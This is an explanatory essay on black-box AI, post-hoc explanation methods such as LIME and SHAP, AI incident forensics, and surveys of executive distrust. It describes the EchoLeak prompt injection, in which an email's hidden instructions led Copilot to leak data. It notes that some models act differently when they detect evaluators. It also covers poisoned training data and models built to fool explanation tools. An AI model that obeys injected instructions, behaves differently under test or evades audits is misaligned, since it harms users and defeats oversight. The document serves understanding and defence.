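# The black box problem and the demand for people who explain and investigate AI decisions

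## What makes an AI system a black box, and what it means to investigate one

Engineers and lawyers call a system a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs, but those who rely on it cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. For example, a bank refuses a loan based on a computer model's output, and the applicant asks why. The clerk can see what went into the model (income, debts, a few years of payments), but often no one at the branch can follow how the model got from those inputs to a refusal.

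A bank clerk asked why an application was refused may answer that the algorithm returned a "no". *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) compares that answer to a parent's "Because I said so", which gives a reason but no insight into how the decision was made. The paper argues that a reason is a practical explanation only if it bears on the purpose of the question, helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least close to the truth. A good answer therefore depends on who is asking. The applicant wants to know what to change before trying again, a regulator wants to know whether the bank applied a lawful rule, and the bank's engineers want to know whether the model malfunctioned. In 2017 three authors at the consultancy Accenture forecast that providing such explanations would become an occupation, and since 2018 European data-protection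 law has given some refused applicants grounds to demand one. Whether anyone can provide it depends on why the system is opaque.

### Where the opacity comes from

In a 2016 paper that much of the later literature starts from, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides how a system works to protect its property or to conceal what it is doing. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is the scale and form of learned models, which combine many variables at once in a way that does not match how people reason.

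COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method, but it let judges keep using COMPAS with written warnings and never as the deciding factor. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if given access, so forced disclosure would solve most of the problem. In a study that Rost cites, COMPAS predicted reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers, so the secrecy does not seem to protect a remarkable method.

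A human explainer can help most when the obstacle is lack of knowledge. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) proposes independent experts who advise the people affected by a decision, along with better teaching of computational thinking. These experts can do nothing about secrecy until the owner or a court opens the files, and Lepri and colleagues point out that companies and governments have clear interests in keeping them closed.

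The two papers disagree about how to deal with the opacity of learned models. Besold and Uckelman hold that developers can address it by building explanation facilities into the system. Lepri and colleagues would rather replace the model with one that people can understand, even if it predicts less accurately. A common way to explain a complex model is to fit a simpler one that imitates it, but Besold and Uckelman concede that this abstracts away from how the original actually works. The explainer can then give the applicant an explanation, but the original model remains as opaque as before.

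Some recent models behave differently when they detect that evaluators are testing them, a difficulty Rost adds to Burrell's list. Rost thinks full access to the model and its training logs does not solve this. The paper is one analyst's reading of six regulatory arrangements and presents the patterns it finds as hypotheses. But the difficulty matters to anyone who reruns a model to learn what it did, because the model may behave differently if it detects a test.

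### Why no line of code states the reason

An interpretable model, unlike a black box, is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on paper, subtracts 40 points for each payment missed in the past year, and requires 100 points for a loan. One applicant earns 130 points for income, years in the job and so on, but has missed one payment, so the score is 90 and the bank refuses the loan. Anyone can redo the sum and see that the applicant would have qualified without the missed payment.

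In a learned model, numbers called weights replace the points, and nobody chooses them one by one. Programmers supply more or less arbitrary starting weights and thousands of past loans with their outcomes. For each loan, the program combines the inputs with the weights to predict the chance of default, then measures the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many rounds, the predictions are good enough to use, and the programmers freeze the weights.

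A person can still read a small model much like a scorecard. In a large neural network, sums feed into further sums through many layers, so the applicant's income is combined with debts, payment history and everything else in hundreds of intermediate figures. The programmers' code contains instructions to multiply, add and adjust, and much the same code could sort photographs. The difference between a refusal and an approval lies in the weights, and nobody could state what a single weight among millions means, so a court that obtained every file would find no line that reads "refuse if the applicant has missed two payments".

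In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe the result as a program with parts that no human set. People may not know which elements come from human instructions, which follow logically from those instructions, and which the machine learned from the data. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent expert has the ability to understand it but no realistic chance of finishing the task, because it has too many connections or because its developer retrains it every few weeks, before a review could finish. It is opaque in principle when nobody is in a position to understand it. They consider virtually every system trained on large datasets opaque in both senses. It is hard to dispute that these systems are opaque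 in practice, but the claim that they are opaque in principle is less secure, because researchers do have methods for inspecting what happens inside a network, and how far those methods will eventually reach is an open question.

### Explanation, audit and forensic analysis

People who talk of "opening the black box" may mean any of four things, which call for different work. The most radical is using an interpretable model, such as the scorecard, which is itself the account of its decisions. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model as it is and uses a separate method to account for an output afterwards. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes asking how a model works from asking what else we can learn from it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction, describing post-hoc accounts as concerned with how a model behaved and why, not with revealing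 how it functions. A post-hoc method might report that missed payments weighed most heavily against our applicant. That is useful, but the method has only approximated the model's computation, and the approximation can be wrong.

For this reason Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions from the start. The opposing argument is that black boxes perform better. Besold and Uckelman wrote in the same year that readable methods generally fell short of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks), and expected sellers in a competitive market to choose performance unless regulation or customers gave them a reason not to. How much the performance gap matters depends on the task. A scorecard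 is a realistic option for a loan decision with a few dozen inputs, but nobody has built one that can do the work of a chatbot.

An audit checks a model before or during its use. An auditor might run ten thousand applications through the bank's model to see whether the refusals fall more heavily on women. This can be worth doing even if no particular refusal was wrong. Forensic analysis starts from a past event and uses preserved evidence to reconstruct what the system did and why. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adds that the findings must withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, and that the investigator works within whatever access the system's owners allow. The paper limits auditing to the time before deployment, though the word commonly covers checks on models in use as well.

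An auditor may find nothing wrong with a model that later refuses someone wrongly, and fully reconstructing one refusal tells an investigator little about how often the same thing happens. Business writing tends to treat these matters as one. MIT Sloan's *What is artificial intelligence explainability?* defines explainability as a quality that enables users "to understand and trust" how models operate. But a manager can trust a model because of a good audit without understanding it, or understand a scorecard well enough to distrust it.

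### What counts as a cause

Anyone who reconstructs an incident has to decide what counts as a cause. Usually, a factor counts if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Anyone can apply this counterfactual test to the scorecard. Without the one missed payment, the score would have been 130 instead of 90 and the bank would have granted the loan, so the missed payment was a cause of the refusal.

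Even in this simple case, an investigator has to test factors in combination as well as one at a time. An applicant with two missed payments scores 50. Removing either one raises the score to 90, but the bank still refuses the loan, so neither missed payment passes the test by itself. If both are removed, the bank lends.

Systems that generate text can produce different outputs from the same input, so a single rerun proves little. Investigators have to compare how often an outcome occurs across many runs with and without the suspected cause. For example, an AI assistant might leak a file in 60 of 100 reruns when a certain email is in the inbox, and in none of 100 when the email is absent. The email would then be a cause of the leaks, even though 40 of the runs with it ended harmlessly.

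In 2025 researchers reported a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its users' mail. An email with hidden instructions could lead the language model inside Copilot to give away private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the case to show how causes form a chain. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools.) The paper looks for faults in a system's training and design, conditions in which people use it, and errors the agent makes while carrying out the task. It places the agent's errors closest to the harm.

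In EchoLeak, the immediate cause, meaning the last step before the harm, was that the model acted on the instructions in the email. There were also several contributing factors, which are conditions that make an incident possible or more likely but are not sufficient to cause it. Copilot could read an inbox that an attacker could write to, and the software around the model blocked neither the malicious text coming in nor the confidential data going out. If any one of these had been absent, the leak would not have happened. Each therefore passes the counterfactual test, and it is a mistake to look for a single cause. Ezell and colleagues suggest sorting causes by who can act on them. A developer can improve the filters, for example, while a company that uses the agent can restrict what it reads.

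Something in the training data, or in the reward (the score that training uses to make some of a model's behaviours more frequent), may also have left the model prone to treat text in an email as an order. Such a cause exists before anyone uses the model and affects every copy of it. The public advisories on EchoLeak do not establish whether there was one. Ezell and colleagues could say only that the model either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or distinguished them and complied anyway. Some incidents also involve no attacker, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask investigators to keep open the possibility that a model working exactly as built produced the harmful output.

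### What an investigator has to go on

The evidence comes in four kinds, and investigators rarely have all of them. Records are the most familiar: logs of the inputs, the outputs, the agent's use of tools and the times of each, along with the model's written reasoning, which often nobody has kept. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI developer Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be built with automatic event recording, though its obligations take effect in stages. Even when a model's written reasoning is available, it does not always match the process that produced the model's action.

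Rerunning the model comes closest to the counterfactual test, since the investigator can change one factor and keep the rest the same. This requires the same model version, settings and documents that the system had at the time, but a provider may have since updated or withdrawn the model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it. Without it, an outsider has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

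People who have the model's weights can also examine its internal activity, meaning the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input, and compare the weights with those of an earlier version known to be sound. The remaining kind of evidence is the training data, which is often the most telling when someone may have tampered with the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify techniques that use either kind of evidence as indicators, not automatic proof of cause. In large models, the results are often approximate, depend on assumptions, and are hard for others to reproduce.

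Access to this evidence is very uneven. The network's internal values may be lost within moments of the event, and the exact text the model was processing is usually lost too unless someone arranged to save it. The training data lasts for years but usually stays with the developer, so the harmed party is often the one least able to get the evidence that would explain the harm.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case of an AI assistant at a financial firm that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer, who has access to everything, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports its findings with high confidence. The firm has its logs and the documents the assistant consulted. It can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reports its findings with medium confidence. A regulator who has only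 the outputs can show a harmful pattern but cannot tell whether it came from the model or from what users and documents fed into it.

Those grades are the paper's own, and nobody has yet tested its scheme on a body of real investigations. The developer's "high confidence" is also hard to reconcile with the paper's warning, because the developer reached it using a technique that the paper classes as an indicator. To apply the counterfactual test properly, the developer would have to retrain the model without the poisoned examples and check whether the steering stopped, which would be expensive for a large model.

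## The 2017 proposal: explainers and the "autopsy" of a decision

In the summer of 2017, H. James Wilson, Paul Daugherty and Nicola Morini-Bianzino, all of Accenture, argued in MIT Sloan Management Review that AI would create jobs as well as destroy them. *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create* described three kinds of new work. Trainers would teach systems how to behave, for example by getting a chatbot to recognise sarcasm. Sustainers would check that systems kept working as intended. Explainers would account for a system's decisions to people who had not built it.

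The argument for explainers rested on three claims: AI systems were becoming more opaque, executives were uneasy about relying on systems they could not follow, and regulation was coming, since the EU's new data-protection law was due to apply from 2018. The second claim can be checked with surveys. Companies would therefore need people who could explain why a system had made a particular decision. One kind of explainer, the algorithm forensics analyst, would perform an "autopsy" when a system made a harmful mistake, to find the cause so that it could be corrected.

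The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a company with an unexplained system can respond without creating a new occupation. It can replace the system with an interpretable model, buy explanation software, or give the work to engineers and lawyers it already employs. The proposal also claimed that the new roles required unprecedented skills. This seems overstated, because auditors had long done comparable work on accounts, and accident investigators on aircraft.

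Their evidence was an Accenture study of more than 1,000 large companies that were already using or testing AI, so it could not show what other companies would need. Accenture had not yet published the study when the article appeared. One reader, Joseph Psotka, complained in the comments that the article gave no numbers for the jobs. Accenture also sells advice on adopting AI, so it stood to gain if companies believed they needed new roles and help filling them. That does not make the forecast wrong, but readers had to take much of it on trust.

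### The three explainer posts

Daugherty and Wilson extended the forecast in their 2018 book *Human + Machine*. *Will your kids be ready for these jobs*, by the columnist Justin Fox, lists the 13 job titles they proposed. Three are for explainers: algorithm forensics analyst, transparency analyst and explainability strategist. The forensics analyst would start work after something had gone wrong. The explainability strategist would work mostly before a system had made any decisions, choosing which kind of AI suited each use.

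Daugherty described the role in Big Think's *How A.I. is making the future of work more human than ever*. Explainers would help an organisation decide when a black box was acceptable, and after a decision they would explain its business consequences. He cited the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona as the kind of event that showed why companies needed explainers. But explaining a decision's consequences is a different job from finding its causes, and a good spokesperson could explain the consequences without knowing how the system worked.

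Fox read the whole chapter and still could not tell exactly what the jobs would involve or what training they would require. According to Murray's (2018) short notice of the book in *Time*, Daugherty and Wilson expected most of the new jobs not to be strictly technical. People would need a basic understanding of the technology, along with judgement and empathy. That description fits the strategist better than the forensics analyst, because the statistical method that the 2017 article recommends for autopsies produces results that are easy to misread.

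### How LIME explains one decision

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is a tool that explains one output by changing the input slightly many times and fitting a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work with any model (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). An analyst only needs to send inputs and read outputs, which is often all the access a vendor allows.

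Suppose a hiring model gives a candidate a high score and an analyst wants to know why. The LIME program first describes the candidate by features that a person can understand and that can be switched on or off, such as "has a degree". It creates thousands of variants by switching features off at random and records the hiring model's score for each. It then gives more weight to variants that more closely resemble the real candidate and fits a simple scorecard to the weighted results. The points on that scorecard are the explanation, and they are supposed to hold only for candidates much like this one.

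Ribeiro and colleagues write the task as a single formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the candidate, f is the hiring model, and ξ(x) is the explanation. G is a family of simple models, usually scorecards, and g is any member of it. The function πₓ weights each variant by its closeness to x. L measures how badly g imitates f. To calculate it, the program squares the gap between the two models' scores for each variant, multiplies it by the variant's weight, and adds up the results. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features that g uses. "Argmin" means the program picks the g with the smallest total of L and Ω(g), so it looks for a short scorecard that imitates f well near x.

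Ribeiro and colleagues make the weights fall with distance along a standard bell-shaped curve whose width the user sets. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that LIME's choices here are rules of thumb with no theory behind them.

### The same decision with two different explanations

A small example shows how much the width can matter. A hiring model gives a score of 0.8 to candidates who have both a degree and expertise in the field, and 0.2 to all others. The candidate being examined has both. With two features there are only four variants, so the analyst can try them all.

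| Degree | Expertise | Hiring model | Scorecard, equal weights | Scorecard, last row almost ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| yes | no | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| no | yes | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| no | no | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.4 |

If all four variants count equally, the best-fitting scorecard starts at 0.05 and adds 0.3 for each feature. The variant with neither feature is furthest from the candidate, so a narrower curve gives it almost no weight. The best-fitting scorecard then starts at −0.4 and adds 0.6 for each feature. The stated importance of a degree has doubled, although the candidate and the decision are the same.

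An analyst can't tell from either scorecard that the model requires both features. A different model that started at 0.05 and added 0.3 for each qualification would produce the same explanation as the equal-weight fit. Under that model, a candidate who lost one qualification would still get some credit for the other, whereas under the actual model the candidate would get none.

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful scorecard if the model behaves irregularly even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the scorecard fits and showing the user the result. That would help with the first scorecard, which is off by 0.15 in every row, but not with the second, which matches the model perfectly on the three rows that count.

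*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation of a complex model supports no conclusion about the model's decision rule unless the developer also vouches that the rule is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. However, a developer who could vouch that the rule is simple would have less need of LIME.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, removes some of the arbitrariness. It starts from a baseline, adds the candidate's features one at a time, and records how much the score rises at each step. Because the order can matter, it averages the increases over all possible orders. With a baseline of "neither feature", adding the degree first doesn't change the score, and then adding expertise raises it by 0.6. In the other order, expertise adds nothing and the degree adds 0.6, so each feature gets 0.3. Adding these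 shares to the baseline score of 0.2 gives the model's 0.8, whereas the equal-weight scorecard reaches only 0.65. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the credit always adds up correctly, gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's share when the model comes to rely on it more.

But the analyst still has to choose the baseline. If the analyst compares the candidate with someone who has a degree and no expertise, SHAP assigns the whole 0.6 to expertise and nothing to the degree. And even with the first baseline, the analyst can't tell from the two values of 0.3 that the degree and the expertise are both required.

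### Whether LIME finds the cause

The counterfactual test answers the hiring question in two queries. Removing either the degree or the expertise drops the score to 0.2, so each was necessary. The LIME program makes the same queries but averages the results, so its output no longer clearly shows that each was necessary.

Some theory supports querying the model directly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and some related methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, even for models much simpler than large neural networks. Querying the model repeatedly can do better, they add, once the user has defined the question precisely. The theorem concerns what can happen, so typical results may be better. It covers methods whose shares always add up, a condition that LIME need not meet.

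An autopsy also requires finding out why the model came to work as it does. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME highlighting the parts of each picture that most influenced the prediction. The number of students who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. Because the same students answered both times, some may have looked harder the second time, but the change is large.

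LIME showed the students that the classifier relied on snow. It could not show them that this was because the experimenters had picked those 20 photographs. Anyone who wanted to correct the classifier would have to look at the training data. LIME therefore finds at most one of the causes of a decision, the part of the input that the model responded to.

### Hiding a discriminatory model

The students were investigating a model whose makers wanted them to find the flaw. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested whether a company could hide a flaw from a regulator who uses these tools. LIME and SHAP both depend on artificial inputs, which tend to look odd because changing features independently can produce combinations that hardly occur in real life. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such inputs, then built models that judged real people by race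 or sex alone but switched to a harmless feature whenever the detector reported an artificial input. The explanations from LIME and SHAP were therefore based mostly on the harmless behaviour.

They used data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, and tested the disguise on a tenth of each dataset, held out from training. When the disguise used one harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first instead of race for every defendant and every community, and instead of sex for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. With one harmless feature, the disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but with two it did so in only 67% and 71%. The models built to fool SHAP also changed some real decisions, agreeing with the original discriminatory models on 75% to 91% of the held-out cases, while those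 built to fool LIME agreed every time.

These were extreme models, and the attack requires an owner who controls the system and intends to deceive. An analyst who examines an employer's own model does not face this threat, though a vendor might try the attack. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so using both is an easy precaution. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. An ordinary audit of outcomes by race or sex would also have exposed the disguised models, because they still discriminated in their decisions about real people.

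A company may also be able to choose a favorable explanation without any disguise. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and Raidl (2022) conclude that when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests, post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to serve the purpose of laws that require transparency. In the hiring example, a company that wants to play down the role of degrees could honestly report 0.3 instead of 0.6, or choose a SHAP baseline that makes the figure zero. According to the 2017 article, regulation would create demand for explainers, so it matters a good deal if their main tool is unsuited to disputes.

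### When the methods disagree

Even analysts with no motive to mislead get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where a past bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

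Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, SHAP and four other methods on four datasets. The other four use the model's internal calculations to see how its output responds to tiny changes in the input. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. LIME and SHAP did agree closely on photographs that the researchers had divided into large regions.

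In a separate survey, 14 people said they encountered such disagreements in their work. Seven chose by personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or the more recent paper. Five had no way of deciding, and only two suggested measuring which explanation matched the model better. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% lacked a principled approach, but that is 12 of 14 people, too small a sample to support a conclusion about the profession.

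Defenders of these methods reply that many disagreements are only apparent. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, all approximate the model near one input. They differ in what they count as near and how they measure error, and none is best in every case. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes much of the conflict to baselines, which lead the methods to measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that two methods can contradict each other only if they calculate the same quantity, and recommends checking this first.

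The reply is correct, as the SHAP example shows. "What distinguishes this candidate from someone with neither qualification?" and "What distinguishes this candidate from other graduates?" have different answers, and both can be true. But the analyst then also has to choose the question, justify the choice and tell the person affected. Most of the practitioners in the survey did not do this.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a more drastic remedy, which is to train the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more often. This could spare analysts some confusion, but it does not guarantee that the explanations are right, because two methods can be wrong in the same way.

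Some of the variation has nothing to do with the question asked, because LIME picks its variants at random and can give different answers for the same input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to this uncertainty early on, and Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, has since measured it. Patel trained a model to predict from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, he repeatedly explained its predictions for 120 people, both with exact ages and with ages grouped into bands. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. In four of the six ways of grouping ages, the grouping changed LIME's figure for age no more than rerunning LIME did.

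SHAP was steadier, but its results still depended on the grouping. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people got a markedly different figure for age, although the model's prediction for them stayed the same. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three were the same throughout. The study covers one model, one dataset and one altered feature, and it did not give the two methods equal computing effort. Still, it suggests that an analyst can trust the ranking more than the numbers.

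### What LIME is still good for

LIME works well for finding reasons to suspect a model. In one test by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages kept back for testing. Anyone who read a few of LIME's explanations could see that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a fresh set of web pages about religion, the classifier was right only 57% of the time.

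Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence that LIME works on such models, but nobody can run the same check on a black box because the right answer is unknown.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it describes, and uses a case of scientific discovery to defend post-hoc methods. A scientist who gets a lead from an imperfect explanation can test that lead in the laboratory, but a rejected job candidate has no similar way to check an explanation and wants to know about the model itself.

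An analyst can still use the scientist's approach. If LIME ranks a degree near the top of the list, the analyst can run it again with other random variants and other widths to see whether the degree stays there. The analyst can then change the degree in realistic applications, alone and together with other features, to see whether the model's decision changes. A statement about cause rests on these direct tests. They require someone who understands weights, baselines and interactions between features, which is more than the basic understanding of technology that the book's predictions allow for.

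### Why the method does not fit an agent's run

LIME needs one input, one output and a manageable list of features to switch off. That was a safe assumption in the 2017 article, because the systems companies then used for hiring or lending mostly worked that way, but AI agents don't. Suppose an airline's AI agent writes down the wrong booking number early in a conversation and cancels the wrong flight 20 steps later. If an analyst applied LIME to the cancellation, it would probably rank the booking number as the most important feature. That would be correct but of little use, because the analyst needs to know how the number came to be wrong.

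Switching off part of the customer's first message does not solve this. The agent might use a different tool at the second step and get different data back, leaving little to compare between the two runs. The analyst would also have to repeat every variant many times, as with any system that generates text. Patel used 5,000 variants for each LIME explanation of a small model, and doing that with complete runs of an agent would be extremely expensive.

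Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tried a different approach on 50 simulated airline tasks. They gave a language model the transcript of each run, a stored record of what the agent did, and had it mark which of six rules the agent had broken. One rule was to keep an accurate account of the situation, such as which booking was being discussed. The model marked this rule as broken in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. They then used SHAP to measure how strongly each kind of violation predicted failure. This produced a plausible ranking across all the runs, but they had to go back to the transcripts to find where any particular run had gone wrong.

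The experiment is small, and the paper's tables give different counts of how many of the 50 runs succeeded. The figures are also correlations, so losing track may not have caused the failures. A difficult task might cause both. But the distinction between a pattern across many runs and the cause of one failure does not depend on those numbers.

When several agents work together, an investigator must also establish which of them did what. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that methods for single models do not address this task. It describes LIME and SHAP as still useful for showing which parts of an agent's input, including messages from other agents, most influenced one of its decisions. The investigator would first have to read the transcripts to find the decision worth examining.

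## Why executives distrust opaque systems: surveys and a retailer's field experiment

The 2017 forecast of explainer jobs assumed that opaque systems made executives uneasy. In MIT Sloan Management Review, the forecasters cited an Accenture study of large companies in which fewer than a third were highly confident that their AI was fair and auditable, and fewer than half were highly confident that it was safe. Only auditability has much to do with opacity. A bank can follow every step of a scorecard and still doubt that it is fair, and an engineer can doubt the safety of a machine with no hidden parts. The figures therefore don't show whether explaining the systems would have reduced the companies' doubts.

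### What executives tell surveyors

In 2025 Harris Poll asked more than 800 senior data executives in eight countries more directly about explanations. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned the survey. According to Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* (2025), 80% of the executives considered an accurate AI decision that nobody could explain riskier than a wrong one that somebody could. This is hard to take literally, since a retailer would rather send the right stock without an explanation than the wrong stock with one. The answer makes more sense if the executives were thinking about blame, or about finding and correcting mistakes, because both are easier to deal with when a decision comes with reasons.

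Of the executives surveyed, 52% said they had delayed or blocked the deployment of AI agents because of concerns about explainability. This is the best survey evidence that opacity slows companies' use of AI, though it relies on the executives' own account of their motives. Other answers suggest less distrust, since only 19% always required agents to show their work before approval, and 69% said AI's business suggestions were taken more seriously than those from people. Dataiku also chose which results to highlight, and its sales benefit from worry about unexplainable AI.

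In 2020 MIT SMR Connections published a survey, sponsored by the analytics software company SAS, in which respondents rated eight risks of AI from 1 to 10 by how much each concerned them. Results that humans cannot explain scored 7, the same as poor returns on investment, bad information, unethical use, biased decisions and unpredictability.

According to EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025), senior executives were on average half as worried as consumers about whether AI followed principles of responsible use. Chief executives were more concerned than other senior executives. Nearly three-quarters of companies had built AI into initiatives across the organisation, but only a third had responsible controls for their current models.

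EY and Accenture both sell advice on governing AI. Accenture treated companies' lack of confidence as a reason to create new roles, while EY treated executives' lack of worry as a reason to tighten controls. Since a consultancy can use either result to sell its services, the headlines deserve little weight. But the comparison with consumers counts against the idea that executives are especially uneasy.

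Directors also seem fairly comfortable with AI. *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026), from the consultancy BCG, surveyed 625 chief executives and board members. Boards were confident that they understood AI, but chief executives were less convinced and worried that hype was distorting the boards' judgement. BCG also took part in a global survey of executives in spring 2025, which received 1,221 responses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* says the survey aimed to learn how far organisations were addressing responsible AI. That is a question about company practice, and a company can have thorough policies whether or not its executives trust its systems.

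Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024) reported that the share of Fortune 500 companies listing AI as a risk factor in their annual reports had risen from 9% to 56% in a year. Among surveyed organisations that flagged such risks, 74% had temporarily paused at least one AI project in the past year. The survey covered more than 1,000 executives in 15 countries, so the pauses were probably common. But neither figure measures concern about opacity specifically, because companies pause projects for many reasons, including cost and poor results, and list risks in annual reports partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

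### What the unease is about

An executive who says "I don't trust a black box" may have any of several worries, and an explanation would relieve some of them better than others.

An explanation helps most when the executive fears having to answer for a decision. Eric Monteiro, a senior vice president at the insurer Sun Life, told MIT SMR Connections that the company often has to defend its models to regulators. If it turns down an application, it must be able to tell them why. Monteiro said that software was getting better at listing the variables that mattered most in a decision. However, such a list is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong in the same ways that explanations from LIME and SHAP can be.

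Fear of hidden bias calls for an audit of outcomes instead, and the auditors may never have to explain an individual decision to anyone.

Other executives worry that they cannot tell when a system will fail. Astrid Undheim, vice president for analytics and AI at the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, described deep-learning models as "too big to be able to explain properly". She wanted to test them much more rigorously and to use them first on low-stakes problems. The consultant Linda Zeger gave the example of a self-driving car tested in typical weather but never in unusually heavy smoke. Explaining the car's past decisions would not reveal how it behaves in smoke, but a written statement of the conditions it was designed for would at least warn the buyer.

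People may also resist advice that contradicts their own experience. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies of this. Drivers were less likely to follow an AI's recommendation when it went against their past experience or what other drivers were doing, and doctors tended to explain away disagreements with an AI. The paper suggests that managers may also be protecting their careers. A manager who defers to the algorithm whenever they disagree may look less expert than it, or unnecessary. This concern gives managers a reason to reject good advice, however clearly someone explains it.

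Some people want to make the final decision themselves. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could use an algorithm that recommended a price or, in another version, one that set the price for them. They adopted the algorithm more often when it only made recommendations. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across the conditions and stages of the experiment, and it fell over time, particularly when the algorithm made the decision. The participants were playing a market game with no real company at stake, but the result suggests that executives might accept an opaque system more readily if they could overrule it, even if they understood it no better.

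### Why insurers want to exclude AI

Insurers price other companies' risks, so their actions are a useful check on what executives say. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, the Financial Times reported on 23 November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* adds that WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims resulting from the use of AI in any form.

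The insurers' stated concerns are mostly about the scale of possible losses rather than the opacity of the models. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a broad and far-reaching technology and that related claims were likely to increase. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that insurers were concerned about systemic, correlated losses. An insurer can absorb a thousand unrelated accidents spread over many years. But if a thousand clients use the same faulty model, they may all claim at once, even if the insurer knows exactly why the model made its mistake.

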